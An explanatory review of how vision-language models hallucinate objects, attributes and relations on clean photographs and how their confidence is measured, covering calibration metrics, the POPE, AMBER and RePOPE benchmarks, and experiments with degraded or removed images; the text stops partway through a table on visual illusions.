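# Hallucination and calibration in vision-language models on clean images

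## What do hallucination and calibration mean for a vision-language model?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes an image and some text and answers in text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read scanned documents and interpret medical images, and some blind people use them to find out what is in front of their phone's camera. The answers are fluent and often right. But a VLM describing a living room may correctly mention the sofa and the television and then add a potted plant that is not in the picture, an error researchers call a hallucination.

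Vision-language models hallucinate on sharp, well-lit photographs as well as blurred or dark ones. A model may describe a plant where any careful person could see there is none, and that sentence often sounds as assured as its description of a sofa that is there. Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often its answers are correct. A calibrated model would still make mistakes, but its confidence would accurately indicate how many to expect.

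### From pixels to words

Many open VLMs have three main parts. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which documents a model family from Alibaba, describes them as a vision encoder, a "merger" and a large language model. The vision encoder is a neural network that divides the image into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. The merger, also called a connector or projector, is a much smaller network that compresses each two-by-two block of these vectors into one and converts it to the format the language model takes as input. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in the older Qwen2.5-VL models, the patch vectors go into the language model's context like any other token (a word or a piece of one).

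The language model then writes the answer one token at a time. Let $x$ stand for the image and the question together, and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the answer. The probability of the whole answer is

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where $y_{<t}$ means the tokens already written. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and appends it, and the step repeats.

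Only part of what the model conditions on is visual. The question is text, and so is everything the model has written so far. The language model has also usually been trained on a lot of text before it receives its first image. Alibaba's engineers started Qwen3-VL from a finished language model and a finished vision encoder, froze both, and trained only the merger on about 67 billion tokens of captions and similar material. They then trained all three parts together on roughly a trillion tokens, which still included plain text. Newer designs separate these stages less clearly. Qwen3.5, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), was trained natively on interleaved text, images and video. The text in that mixture presumably has the same regularities as any other text.

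Those regularities are strong enough that a language model gives "yellow" a high probability after "the banana is", even without an image. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (Han, Hao and colleagues, 2025) gives yellow bananas and cats sitting on couches as examples of plausible details that models may report when the image does not show them.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can answer visual questions from the text alone. They gave four leading models of late 2025, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, the questions from six visual benchmarks without the pictures and without telling them that pictures were missing. The models kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they reached with the pictures. Some of that is surely luck, since many such questions are multiple-choice. A right answer is still poor evidence that a model used the picture, though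 the experiment does not prove that a model ignores a picture it does have. A model that answers from expectation will call both a yellow banana and a green one yellow, and the wrong answer will read just like the right one. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) makes the same criticism of benchmark scores in general.

### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a statement about the image that the image does not support. Most classifications start from three types. An object hallucination introduces something absent, such as a potted plant in an example from Han and colleagues. An attribute hallucination gives a visible object a wrong property. *GLSim* (2025) gives the example of "a red car" when the car is blue. A relation hallucination misstates how objects are related, as when a caption says the cat is on the table but the cat is under it.

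Benchmarks define these types differently. Han and colleagues count a wrong number of objects as an attribute error, while other test sets treat it as a separate category. *HalLoc* (2025), a dataset that marks hallucinations token by token, classifies the position of a single object ("door to the left of the image") as an attribute and adds a type for wrong descriptions of the whole scene. It also marks only the noun when an object does not exist, so "a green potted plant" counts as one error if there is no plant in the image, while another benchmark might count two. Error rates by type are therefore hard to compare across benchmarks, even when the labels match.

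Asadi and colleagues use a separate term, mirage, for a model's description of an image that nobody supplied. The distinction is useful because a hallucination, in the sense used for clean images, is an error about an image the model was given.

### Clean images and sufficient images

A clean image has no added or accidental degradation, such as blur, noise, compression or darkness, and lets a careful person answer the question. An image can meet either condition without meeting the other.

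VizWiz, a collection of photographs that blind people took with their phones and the questions they asked about them, has examples of both kinds of failure. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018) instructed annotators to write "Unsuitable Image" when the picture was too poor to answer from and "Unanswerable" when the image could not settle the question. In *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?*, Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari (2019) asked crowd workers why ten people had answered the same question differently. Their nine reasons included a low-quality image and, separately, a good image in which the answer is not present. At least two workers blamed low quality in 23.8% of the VizWiz cases, compared with 2.6% in VQA 2.0, a dataset whose photographs did not come from blind users.

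Some questions about an image cannot be answered because the image lacks the necessary evidence. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) gives the example of asking whether a woman in a picture has perfect pitch. The fitting reply is that it is impossible to tell. If the quality of a photograph is too low, the fitting reply is that there is a problem with the picture.

Degrading an image often leaves the evidence in it intact. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) degraded 100 photographs of food in six ways and had the small model Qwen2-VL-2B choose among four dishes for each. The strongest motion blur lowered accuracy only from 99% to 93%. The blurred pictures looked worse but mostly still showed the dish. Severe darkness lowered accuracy to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

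Whether an image contains enough evidence depends on the question, so a sharp photograph of a parked car can be clean for a question about the car's colour but not for one about its owner. If a supposedly clean test set includes questions that can't be answered from the images, a model's low confidence on them may reflect missing evidence, and it reveals little about whether the model can detect its own misreadings.

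### How a model can signal doubt

The simplest signal is verbalised confidence, where the user asks for a number and the model writes "90%". Models also hedge in ordinary words ("probably", "appears to be"). This reads naturally but is hard to score, because someone has to decide what probability "probably" stands for. A model can also abstain, by declining to answer or by picking an option such as "I cannot tell", and this can change which answers enter the statistics. For factuality questions, *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) computes calibration only over the questions a model attempted, so a model that skips its hardest cases could look better calibrated.

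Token probability is a different kind of signal, because the model does not write it down. Software reads it from the distribution that produced the answer. Ferdous averages it over the answer's tokens:

$$c = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x).$$

Some methods are hybrids. *Certainly Uncertain* (Chandu, Li and colleagues, 2024), for example, asks the model whether its own answer is correct and measures confidence as the probability of the token "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

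These signals can disagree, and each has a weakness that comes from how it is produced. The model generates a stated "90" as text, by the same process as the word "yellow", and Ferdous suspects that small models fall back on a stock number. Token probability depends on wording as well as content, so a model that splits its probability between "sofa" and "couch" will give each word a low value even if it is not uncertain about the object. Token probability can also be high for a hallucinated answer, as Zhang and Carlone (2026) point out in *FUSE*. Some commercial models return only text, so outside users can't see token probabilities and have to rely on what the model writes.

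### Uncertainty in the input and in the model

Statisticians divide uncertainty by its source. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) made one version of this division standard for vision. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the observations, and epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty in the model that enough data would remove. For example, more photographs of cats may well help a model that confuses two breeds, but they will not restore the detail lost in a blurred photograph.

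Papers on VLMs draw the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in different places. Zhang and Carlone count ambiguous questions, along with noisy pixels, as sources of aleatoric uncertainty. Liu, Wang and He (2025), in *The Role of Model Confidence on Bias Effects in Measured Uncertainties*, tie aleatoric uncertainty to the existence of several valid answers. When a sharp picture lacks the object asked about, Chandu and colleagues classify the uncertainty as epistemic because information is missing, although it is missing from the input. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-UQBench*, consider the division too coarse. They sort VizWiz examples by whether the uncertainty comes from the image, the text or the combination, and include a clean set with little uncertainty of any kind. They also relay the objection that whether uncertainty is "irreducible" depends on what one can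 do next, since a user may be able to retake the photograph but the model cannot.

For an error on a clean, sufficient image the dispute hardly matters. A careful person gets the right answer from the same pixels, so neither noise nor missing evidence explains the mistake. What remains is the model. Liu and colleagues have a decomposition that makes this exact for questions with one valid answer. It uses entropy, $H$, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers:

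$$H = H_{\text{epistemic}} + P(\text{correct}) \times H_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

The aleatoric term is the entropy among the valid answers alone, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. The epistemic term groups all valid answers into a single outcome and measures how probability is spread across that outcome and each wrong answer. If only one answer is valid, its rescaled probability is 1, so the aleatoric term is 0.

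However, entropy measures the spread of the model's distribution, which may be far narrower than the model's reliability warrants. Suppose a VLM assigns 98% to "red" and 2% to "blue" for a car that is blue. The entropy is about 0.10 (with natural logarithms), compared with 0.69 for an even split. The error comes entirely from the model's limits, but its distribution contains almost no sign of the error.

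### Measuring calibration

If a model assigns 90% confidence to a set of answers, Xuan and colleagues write, about 90% of them should be correct. The usual measure of departure from this is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width, and compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin $B_m$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|.$$

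The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - o_i)^2.$$

For both measures, lower is better. Error-detection AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) concerns the order of the confidences and ignores their size. Draw one correct and one wrong answer at random and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence; AUROC, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) puts it, is how often you would win. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives the formula, with $C^+$ and $C^-$ for the confidences of the correct and the wrong answer and half credit for ties:

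$$\text{AUROC} = P(C^+ > C^-) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(C^+ = C^-).$$

A value of 1 means that every correct answer outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than a coin flip.

For example, a model might give ten answers, each with a stated confidence of 90%, and get seven right. All ten fall into one bin, where accuracy is 0.7 and confidence is 0.9, so the ECE is 0.20. Each correct answer adds $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds $(0.9-0)^2 = 0.81$, so the Brier score is $(7 \times 0.01 + 3 \times 0.81)/10 = 0.25$. The AUROC is 0.5 because all 21 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer are tied in confidence.

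If the model instead outputs 70% confidence for all ten answers, its confidence equals its accuracy and the ECE drops to 0. The Brier score improves to 0.21, the lowest possible when every answer gets the same confidence. The AUROC stays at 0.5 because all 21 pairs are still ties. The model is now perfectly calibrated by the standard measure, but its confidence doesn't help a user identify the three wrong answers.

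| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 70% for all ten | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 90% for the seven correct, 60% for the three wrong | 0.25 | 0.115 | 1 |

The last row is the reverse case. Its ECE is the worst of the three because answers with 60% confidence are never right, but a user who rejects everything below 75% removes every error and no correct answers. Work on language models has made both points. According to *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025), a perfectly calibrated model can still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones, and according to *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025), a high AUROC does not make the confidence values accurate.

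A single score that combines accuracy and confidence can be misleading. Chandu and colleagues propose a confidence-weighted accuracy, which adds the model's confidence for a correct answer and subtracts it for a wrong one. They found that this score tends to rise as ECE falls. On the ten answers, however, the score is higher when ECE is higher. It is 0.28 at a flat 70% confidence and 0.36 at a flat 90%, and it would reach 0.40 at 100%. A uniform increase in confidence raises the score whenever the model is right more than half the time.

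Qwen2-VL-2B came close to the case of the ten answers, with a stated confidence that stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 whatever the picture. Ferdous applied temperature scaling to it, a correction that adjusts all confidences with one fitted number. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which drew wide attention to overconfident networks, had recommended the method. Fitted on clean photographs, where the model was almost always right, the correction raised its confidence to about 0.99 and cut the ECE from 0.090 to 0.002. On severely darkened photographs, the same correction raised the ECE from 0.650 to 0.756. Rescaling could not make the nearly constant confidence distinguish good answers from bad ones.

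AUROC is undefined when a model makes no errors, a practical drawback that matters most on easy, clean pictures. Ferdous's 100 clean photographs produced about one error, so any AUROC computed from them depends on a single answer. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a useful figure to read alongside AUROC, the share of errors made with a confidence of 0.9 or more. In the first row of the table, that share is 100%.

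Ties like those in the example also occur on clean images. A degradation detector, meaning a model that has learned only to lower its confidence when an image looks bad, will give much the same confidence to all its answers on clean images, whether they are right or wrong. Its AUROC there will be about 0.5, even if its ECE is good. To lower its confidence when it makes errors on clean images, a model must have learned to respond to something other than visible defects.

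## How often do models hallucinate on clean images?

The hallucination rate depends on the task. When a question names one absent object, most good open models of 2025 wrongly report that it is present a few per cent of the time or less. When the same models describe a photograph in their own words, about a third of the descriptions mention at least one object that isn't there.

### Counting invented objects

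POPE, a benchmark from 2023, consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?". As Neuhaus and Hein (2025) explain in *RePOPE*, it usually uses 500 photographs from Microsoft COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which annotators marked 80 kinds of object. POPE has three versions, each with three questions per photograph about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent, for a total of 1,500 "yes" and 1,500 "no" questions. The versions differ only in how they choose the absent objects. The random version picks at random from the objects the annotators did not mark. The popular version uses the unmarked objects that are most frequent in the dataset, and the adversarial version uses those that most often appear with the objects in the photograph.

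If a photograph shows a laid dining table with no chairs around it, "Is there a chair in the image?" would be a typical adversarial question, because chairs usually come with tables. A model that answers "yes" has produced a false alarm, which POPE counts as a hallucination. InternVL2.5-26B, an open model from 2024, gave 60 false alarms on the 1,500 random questions whose correct answer was "no", a rate of 4%. On the adversarial "no" questions about the same photographs, it gave 361, or 24%.

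POPE's main score, F1, mixes false alarms with misses:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

$TP$ is the number of present objects the model reports as present, $FP$ the number of absent objects it reports as present and $FN$ the number of present objects it misses. For InternVL2.5-26B on the adversarial version, this gives $2804/(2804 + 361 + 98) = 0.859$. PaliGemma2-3B, which answers yes much less often, scores 0.866, with only 64 false alarms but 305 missed objects. The two F1 scores are almost equal, yet InternVL2.5-26B reports 24% of absent objects as present and PaliGemma2-3B only 4%. F1 alone is therefore a poor guide to how often a model hallucinates.

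AMBER, another benchmark, also has yes/no questions, but it scores free descriptions as well. One of its metrics, CHAIR, is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the picture. If a model writes "A man and his dog sit on a bench next to a bicycle" and there is no bicycle, one of the four objects is invented, so the description's CHAIR score is 25%. AMBER's hallucination rate is a cruder measure, the share of descriptions with at least one invented object. A description with one invented object counts the same as a description with three. AMBER also reports coverage, the share of the annotated content that the description mentions.

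### Rates for open models

Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, ran seven open models on both benchmarks. These are their results on the original photographs, in per cent:

| Model | POPE false alarms | AMBER invented objects (CHAIR) | AMBER descriptions with a hallucination | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 3 | 8.1 | 26.9 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1 | 6.8 | 32.8 | 47.6 |
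| Qwen3-VL-4B | 1 | 7.2 | 35.6 | 52.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 2 | 5.1 | 31.7 | 52.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 | 5.5 | 26.7 | 46.6 |
| Molmo-7B | 5 | 8.4 | 47.0 | 65.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4 | 7.4 | 31.7 | 49.4 |

The POPE column is based on only 300 questions. The correct answer to 151 of them is "no", so a rate of 1% means one or two wrong answers. The models could also choose "unknown" in this run, but they hardly ever did on undamaged photographs.

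Descriptions by LLaVA-1.5, from 2023, contain hallucinations about as often as those by the 2025 models Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and Gemma 3, so there is little sign of progress on this measure in two years. Small differences in the column mean little, however. Han and colleagues report 36.4% for a LLaVA-1.5 model on the same benchmark, almost five points more than Lan and colleagues found, so the set-up alone can probably change the figure by that much.

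The AMBER hallucination rate also depends on how much a model says. Molmo covers the most annotated content and has the most descriptions with a hallucination. Qwen3-VL-32B covers the least and has nearly the fewest, even though it invents a larger share of the objects it names than most of the other models do. A developer could lower the rate simply by making a model's descriptions shorter.

Much of the gap between Qwen3-VL-8B's 1% on POPE and 33% on AMBER arises because POPE scores one object per question, while the AMBER figure counts descriptions with at least one invented object. If each object a model mentions has a 6.8% chance of being invented, and the errors are independent, a description with five or six objects will contain at least one invented object about a third of the time.

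Some of the gap is real, though. Han and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 short yes/no questions about things it had mentioned in its own long descriptions, and checked 100 of the answers by hand. When the model said an object was absent, it was right 94% of the time, so it could evidently recognise many of its own inventions when asked directly. POPE therefore tests a model where it does best, and a low hallucination rate on POPE doesn't guarantee a low rate in captions.

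### Frontier models

Comparable figures for the leading commercial models are scarce. Developers report safety tests of new models in system cards, but the image tests in them do not always measure hallucination. The vision section of OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 reports whether the model avoids unsafe output when given disallowed combinations of text and images. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party digest of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, the card's test of "input hallucinations" uses 500 prompts that call for tools the model does not have and 500 in which an attachment or other content is missing. A model can do well on both sets and still misread a photograph it is given.

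The best-publicised figures for frontier models also come from tests with missing images. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on Phantom-0, a set of 200 visual questions in 20 categories with no picture attached. All the leading models tested, including three releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and two of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, confidently described visual details in over 60% of cases. The rate rose to between 90% and 100% when prompts included extra instructions of the sort evaluators often add. These descriptions are mirages, as defined earlier. They show that the models will describe things without evidence, but the figures don't measure how often models hallucinate when given a clear photograph.

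*Losing the Plot* (Shin, Sampson and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 100 multiple-choice questions about undamaged charts, which the researchers had picked for their complexity. The questions were written in the style of a Korean school examination, and each asked which statement about a chart was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 88 right, Claude Sonnet 4 got 76 and ChatGPT-4o (a model from 2024) got 70. On the simpler charts from the real examinations for the first two grades, the same models scored between 97 and 100 out of 100. The models' explanations for their wrong answers included invented values and misread trends, but also unsupported logical steps, which need not involve misreading the chart. The error rates of 12% to 30% on the harder charts are therefore an upper limit on hallucination in the chosen answers.

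All these models are at least several releases old. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding*, a newsletter post from June 2026, says that leading models struggled until recently with simple tasks such as reading an analogue clock or counting the items in a picture. That suggests they have improved, but the post gives no hallucination rate. It isn't safe to assume that the one-third figure for open models' descriptions applies to the frontier models of 2026, or that the problem has gone away.

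### Wrong labels and unclear pictures

A POPE hallucination is a disagreement between a model and an annotator, and the annotator may be wrong. Neuhaus and Hein therefore re-annotated all 500 photographs, with two people agreeing on each label. They marked an object as visible, not visible or ambiguous.

Of the objects that POPE lists as present, 9.3% were not in the picture and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Annotators had mislabeled a scooter as a motorcycle, parsley as broccoli, and a kite carried over someone's shoulder as an umbrella. Of the objects it lists as absent, only 1.7% were visible, typically people in the background or chairs behind a tennis player, and another 4.3% were ambiguous. Many of the ambiguous cases depended on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear is a bear.

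The corrections removed most of the models' apparent misses and left the average rate of false alarms almost where it was:

| Model | False alarms, POPE | False alarms, RePOPE | Misses, POPE | Misses, RePOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 14.4% | 13.9% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 4.3% | 3.9% | 16.9% | 6.6% |
| Ovis2-8B | 5.1% | 5.0% | 14.0% | 5.4% |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 2.7% | 2.9% | 20.3% | 9.9% |

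The averages hide opposite changes on the adversarial and random versions. On the adversarial version the rate fell (from 24% to 21% for InternVL2.5-26B), because it asks about objects that often appear together, and these are more likely to be in the picture without an annotator having noticed. On the random version InternVL2.5-26B's rate rose from 4.0% to 6.9%, and the number of false alarms nearly doubled for most models. About 140 questions that POPE had marked "yes" were relabeled "no", and InternVL2.5-26B had agreed with the wrong label on at least 51 of them. These new false alarms are milder errors, such as calling a scooter a motorcycle, in which the model misnames an object that is in the picture and the human annotators made the same mistake.

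Hallucination in POPE's sense thus remains after the labels are corrected. Total error falls much more, from 9.5% to 5.2% for Ovis2-8B. *SpecLook* (2026) reports an even larger drop for a system that accepts some answers after a single view of the image and examines other questions further. Among the accepted answers to POPE questions, 234 were wrong by the original labels. RePOPE's labels made 137 of them correct and removed 41 as ambiguous, leaving 56 wrong. This 76% reduction should not be used as a general correction factor for hallucination rates, because the system accepts only answers it scores as reliable and the count combines misses with false alarms.

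Wrong labels affect measures of confidence even more than they affect accuracy. If a model answers with high confidence that an image contains no motorcycle, but the label wrongly lists one, the answer is counted as a confident error. With corrected labels, the AUROC of *SpecLook*'s main reliability score rose from 80.5% to 89.6% with one underlying model and from 80.4% to 89.0% with another, although the scores themselves did not change. Some apparent overconfidence on clean images may therefore be due to bad annotation, and in a study with few true errors that share could be large.

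Whether the photographs are clean is harder to establish. POPE picks COCO images at random from those with at least three marked objects, a procedure that doesn't exclude dark or blurred ones. RePOPE partly checks whether the images show enough to answer the questions, because two people could settle about 91% of them from the picture alone. Crowd workers blamed a poor image in only 2.6% of the cases from VQA 2.0, which also uses COCO photographs. If the share in POPE is similar, poor images cannot account for a false-alarm rate of 14%. They could account for a good part of a rate of 1% or 2%, so claims about the best scores need a hand-checked set of pictures.

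AMBER's hallucination rates are similarly uncertain. A model writing a long description has many chances to mention something real that the annotators left out, so some of the recorded hallucinations may be correct. RePOPE covers only POPE, and its correction does not transfer to free-form descriptions.

### Making the pictures worse

If poor image quality caused most hallucinations, spoiling the images should produce many more of them. Lan and colleagues spoiled theirs in two main ways. They blacked out the top half of each picture, or the top half and the lower left quarter. They also mixed the picture $I$ with random noise $N$,

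$$I' = (1-p)\,I + p\,N,$$

with $p$ at 0.5 or 0.75. They call this "blur", but it is closer to heavy static on a television screen, and at 0.75 only a quarter of the mixture comes from the original.

The averages of their AMBER results over the seven models are as follows, in per cent:

| Picture | Invented objects (CHAIR) | Coverage | Descriptions with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.9 | 50.2 | 33.2 |
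| Noise, p = 0.5 | 7.3 | 49.2 | 31.1 |
| Noise, p = 0.75 | 9.1 | 45.8 | 33.5 |
| Top half black | 9.8 | 43.2 | 40.8 |
| Three quarters black | 10.3 | 36.1 | 34.0 |

Replacing the photographs with blends of 75% noise and 25% photograph left the share of descriptions containing a hallucination about the same. The rate fell from 32.8% to 26.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, while Gemma 3 had the largest increase, from 26.7% to 33.6%. Blacking out the top half of the photographs raised the rate by nearly 19 points for Qwen3-VL-4B and by 13 for Qwen3-VL-8B, but hardly at all for LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.

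The rate stayed flat under noise partly because the descriptions became shorter or vaguer. Coverage fell, which gave the models fewer chances to go wrong, but the share of mentioned objects that were invented rose from 6.9% to 9.1%. The benchmark may also undercount hallucinations, because its annotations describe the undamaged picture, so a lucky guess about something behind the noise or the black area counts as correct. Even so, on these figures the per-object rate on the original photographs was already about three quarters of the rate under heavy noise. Poor image quality adds to hallucination in free descriptions, but most of it must have another source. One candidate is expectations learned from text, which the next section covers.

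The results on POPE are more mixed. Accuracy held up well under moderate damage but not under heavy noise, although Lan and colleagues stress its robustness. With the top half of the image black, every model scored between 85% and 89%, down from 94–98%. With heavy noise, accuracy fell to between 54% and 75%, on a test where guessing yields 50%. For most models, the drop came from misses. When Qwen3-VL-8B could also answer "unknown", heavy noise raised its misses from 5% to 54% but its false alarms only from 1% to 7%. Gemma 3 was the exception, and answered "yes" to every question it still answered.

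Lan and colleagues also left the images intact and randomly deleted patch vectors after the vision encoder had processed them. Removing 75% of the vectors lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5 by only about three points. They acknowledge that this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the encoder has already mixed information between patches and the remaining vectors may still contain some information from the deleted ones.

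### Taking the picture away

In the "no image" condition, the models received a plain black image because some of them do not accept a question without an image. On POPE, accuracy fell to about 50% for six of the seven models because they almost always answered "no", which is a sensible answer to "Is there a dog in the image?" when the image is black. Gemma 3 answered "yes" to about a third of the questions, whether or not the object had been in the original image.

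When asked to describe the black picture, Gemma 3 hallucinated in 99.9% of its descriptions, Qwen3-VL-8B in 95.5%, Qwen3-VL-4B in 78.8% and LLaVA-1.5 in 64.3%. Qwen3-VL-32B did so in only 5.1%, and InternVL3 and Molmo in none. InternVL3 and Molmo also scored zero on coverage, so they may have declined or written something the scoring software could not use. Lan and colleagues caution that the extreme values may reflect how particular models interact with the evaluator. Still, the four worst models hallucinate in most of their descriptions of the black picture, compared with about a third when noise leaves some of the scene visible, so they do use the picture, if only coarsely.

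In a further experiment, Lan and colleagues removed only the object in question from photographs that contained it. They blacked out its exact outline, then a whole box around it, and finally had an image editor replace it with something unrelated. Qwen3-VL-8B said "yes" to 99% of the originals, 94% of the images with the outline blacked out, and 84% of those with the box blacked out. Some of these answers are reasonable, because a black silhouette in the shape of a person is decent evidence of a person. Errors on the images with replaced objects are harder to justify, because the object was gone and the rest of the scene was intact. The models still reported the object in 27% (Qwen3-VL-4B) to 63% (LLaVA-1.5) of these cases.

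That experiment covers only 117 edited pictures, which the researchers checked by hand, and editing can leave traces. But these flaws can't easily explain such a large difference from the ordinary POPE rates of 1% to 12%. A false-alarm rate depends on how strongly the rest of the picture suggests the missing object, and POPE's absent objects, even the adversarial ones, are mostly easy to reject. For a similar reason, Neuhaus and Hein recommend complementing POPE with DASH-B, a benchmark with harder absent objects.

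### The "unknown" option

A model that must answer "yes" or "no" cannot show doubt in its answer, so Lan and colleagues repeated the POPE test with "unknown" as an allowed reply. On the original, undamaged photographs, the models chose "unknown" for 0% to 3% of questions, and the option caught almost none of their errors. Qwen3-VL-8B never chose it, though it got 3% of the questions wrong.

Heavy noise had a large effect on two models. Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" for 81% of the noisy pictures and Gemma 3 for 78%, while Molmo did so for 16% and the other four models for 3% or less. When three quarters of the picture was blacked out, Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" for only 5% of questions and Gemma 3 for 9%. Neither chose it when the entire picture was black.

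These results don't settle whether the two models react to the look of noise or to missing evidence. Noise leaves open whether the object is there, whereas a plain black picture contains no dog, so "no" is a defensible answer. The partly blacked-out pictures fit the first explanation better, since an object could be behind the black area, but even there a model may take the question to be about what is visible. Separating the two explanations would require pictures that look normal but still leave the answer open.

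### Where image quality matters more

Reading the name of a medicine takes much more visual detail than recognising that a room contains a sofa, and the results are quite different. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,859 photographs of household products from VizWiz, taken by blind and low-vision people. They labelled each photograph for blur, bad framing, rotation and other problems, and had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.2 90B and Molmo 72B identify the product.

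The best model was accurate on 98% of photographs without quality problems. On photographs with a problem, GPT-4.1 did best at 75%, and its accuracy was 69% on those with several problems. Garg and colleagues illustrate the drop with six photographs of products such as a can of soup and a cake mix. Sighted people can recognise every product, but none of the four models identified them fully and accurately.

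Photographs with image problems may also show products that are harder to identify. Garg and colleagues used a regression to separate the two effects and found that both mattered, with rounded cans and nutrition facts panels also lowering accuracy. Some failures are not hallucinations. A caption that says "a can of soup" without the flavour is unhelpful, but it doesn't make anything up. In Garg and colleagues' survey of 86 blind and low-vision users of AI tools, the error people encountered most often in product captions was missing information, such as a brand name or the ingredients.

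Even with those deductions, image quality is clearly the main factor here. The chart results show the same pattern, with strong Gaussian blur cutting Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 88 to 54. For tasks that depend on small print, even lowering confidence based only on detected image degradation would often be correct. On GPT-4.1's figures for product photographs, the answers flagged this way would have more than ten times the error rate of the rest.

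## Why do models hallucinate on clean images?

A VLM's answer also depends on the question, the text it has already written and the patterns it learned in training, none of which depends on image quality. Several experiments isolate these influences by changing one while keeping the image fixed, or by removing the image.

### Expectations from text and the bias towards "yes"

A language prior is what a model expects from text alone, such as the yellow banana. One that is easy to measure is a tendency to answer "yes". Liu, Deng and Zach (2025), in *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation*, put POPE questions to LLaVA-1.5 about photographs from GQA, a second collection of everyday scenes. The correct answer was "yes" half the time, but the model said "yes" more often than that:

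| POPE version | "Yes" answers | Present objects reported | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60% | 96% | 24% |
| Popular | 71% | 96% | 47% |
| Adversarial | 77% | 96% | 57% |

False alarms rose from 24% in the version with random absent objects to 57% in the version whose absent objects best fit the scene. The versions differ only in their absent objects, so picture quality cannot explain the rise. Some of the "absent" objects may really be in the pictures, since RePOPE's corrections cover only the COCO photographs.

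LLaVA-1.5 also often answered "yes" without a picture. In a run that sampled each word from the most likely candidates, it answered "yes" to 1,207 of the 3,000 random-version questions both with and without the picture, so its yes-rate without the picture was at least 40%. Liu, Deng and Zach conclude that the VLM's bias comes from its language model. The overlap alone is weak evidence for that, because half of the objects were in the pictures and "yes" was the correct answer for those. The bias also depends on what replaces the picture. When Lan and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 a plain black image, it almost always answered "no".

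A change to the way the answer is read out provides better evidence. The language model inside a VLM is a stack of layers, and software normally takes the answer from the last one. Liu, Deng and Zach took it from the layer with the lowest energy, a quantity computed from the layer's raw scores $f_y$ for all the words $y$ in the vocabulary:

$$E = -\log \sum_y e^{f_y}.$$

This was usually the second-last layer. On the adversarial questions, false alarms fell from 57% to 28% while misses rose from 4% to 12%, so accuracy rose from 69% to 80%. The images and the model's weights were unchanged, so the network already contained enough visual information to reject many of the absent objects. But part of the gain came from a general shift towards answering "no". On the random COCO questions, where LLaVA-1.5 had no bias to correct, the same method lowered accuracy by about two points.

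All three models in the experiment date from 2023. Some newer models lean towards "no" instead. PaliGemma2-3B, for example, has many misses and few false alarms. A bias towards "yes" therefore explains the errors of only some models.

### Recalled answers

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two circles of the same size look different to most people because one is surrounded by large circles and the other by small ones. Many texts about the illusion give the correct answer, that the two circles are the same size. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the drawings so that this answer became wrong.

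They did this for 27 classic illusions of size, colour and orientation and tested 15 models. For each drawing they asked a question and its opposite, such as whether the two targets are the same and whether they are different, and gave credit only if both answers were right. They also made control drawings that keep the two targets but leave out the pattern that causes the illusion. These are some of the results, in per cent correct:

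| Model | Original illusion | Changed illusion | Original control | Changed control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7 | 4.5 | 96.6 | 52.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5 | 20.9 | 92.1 | 50.2 |
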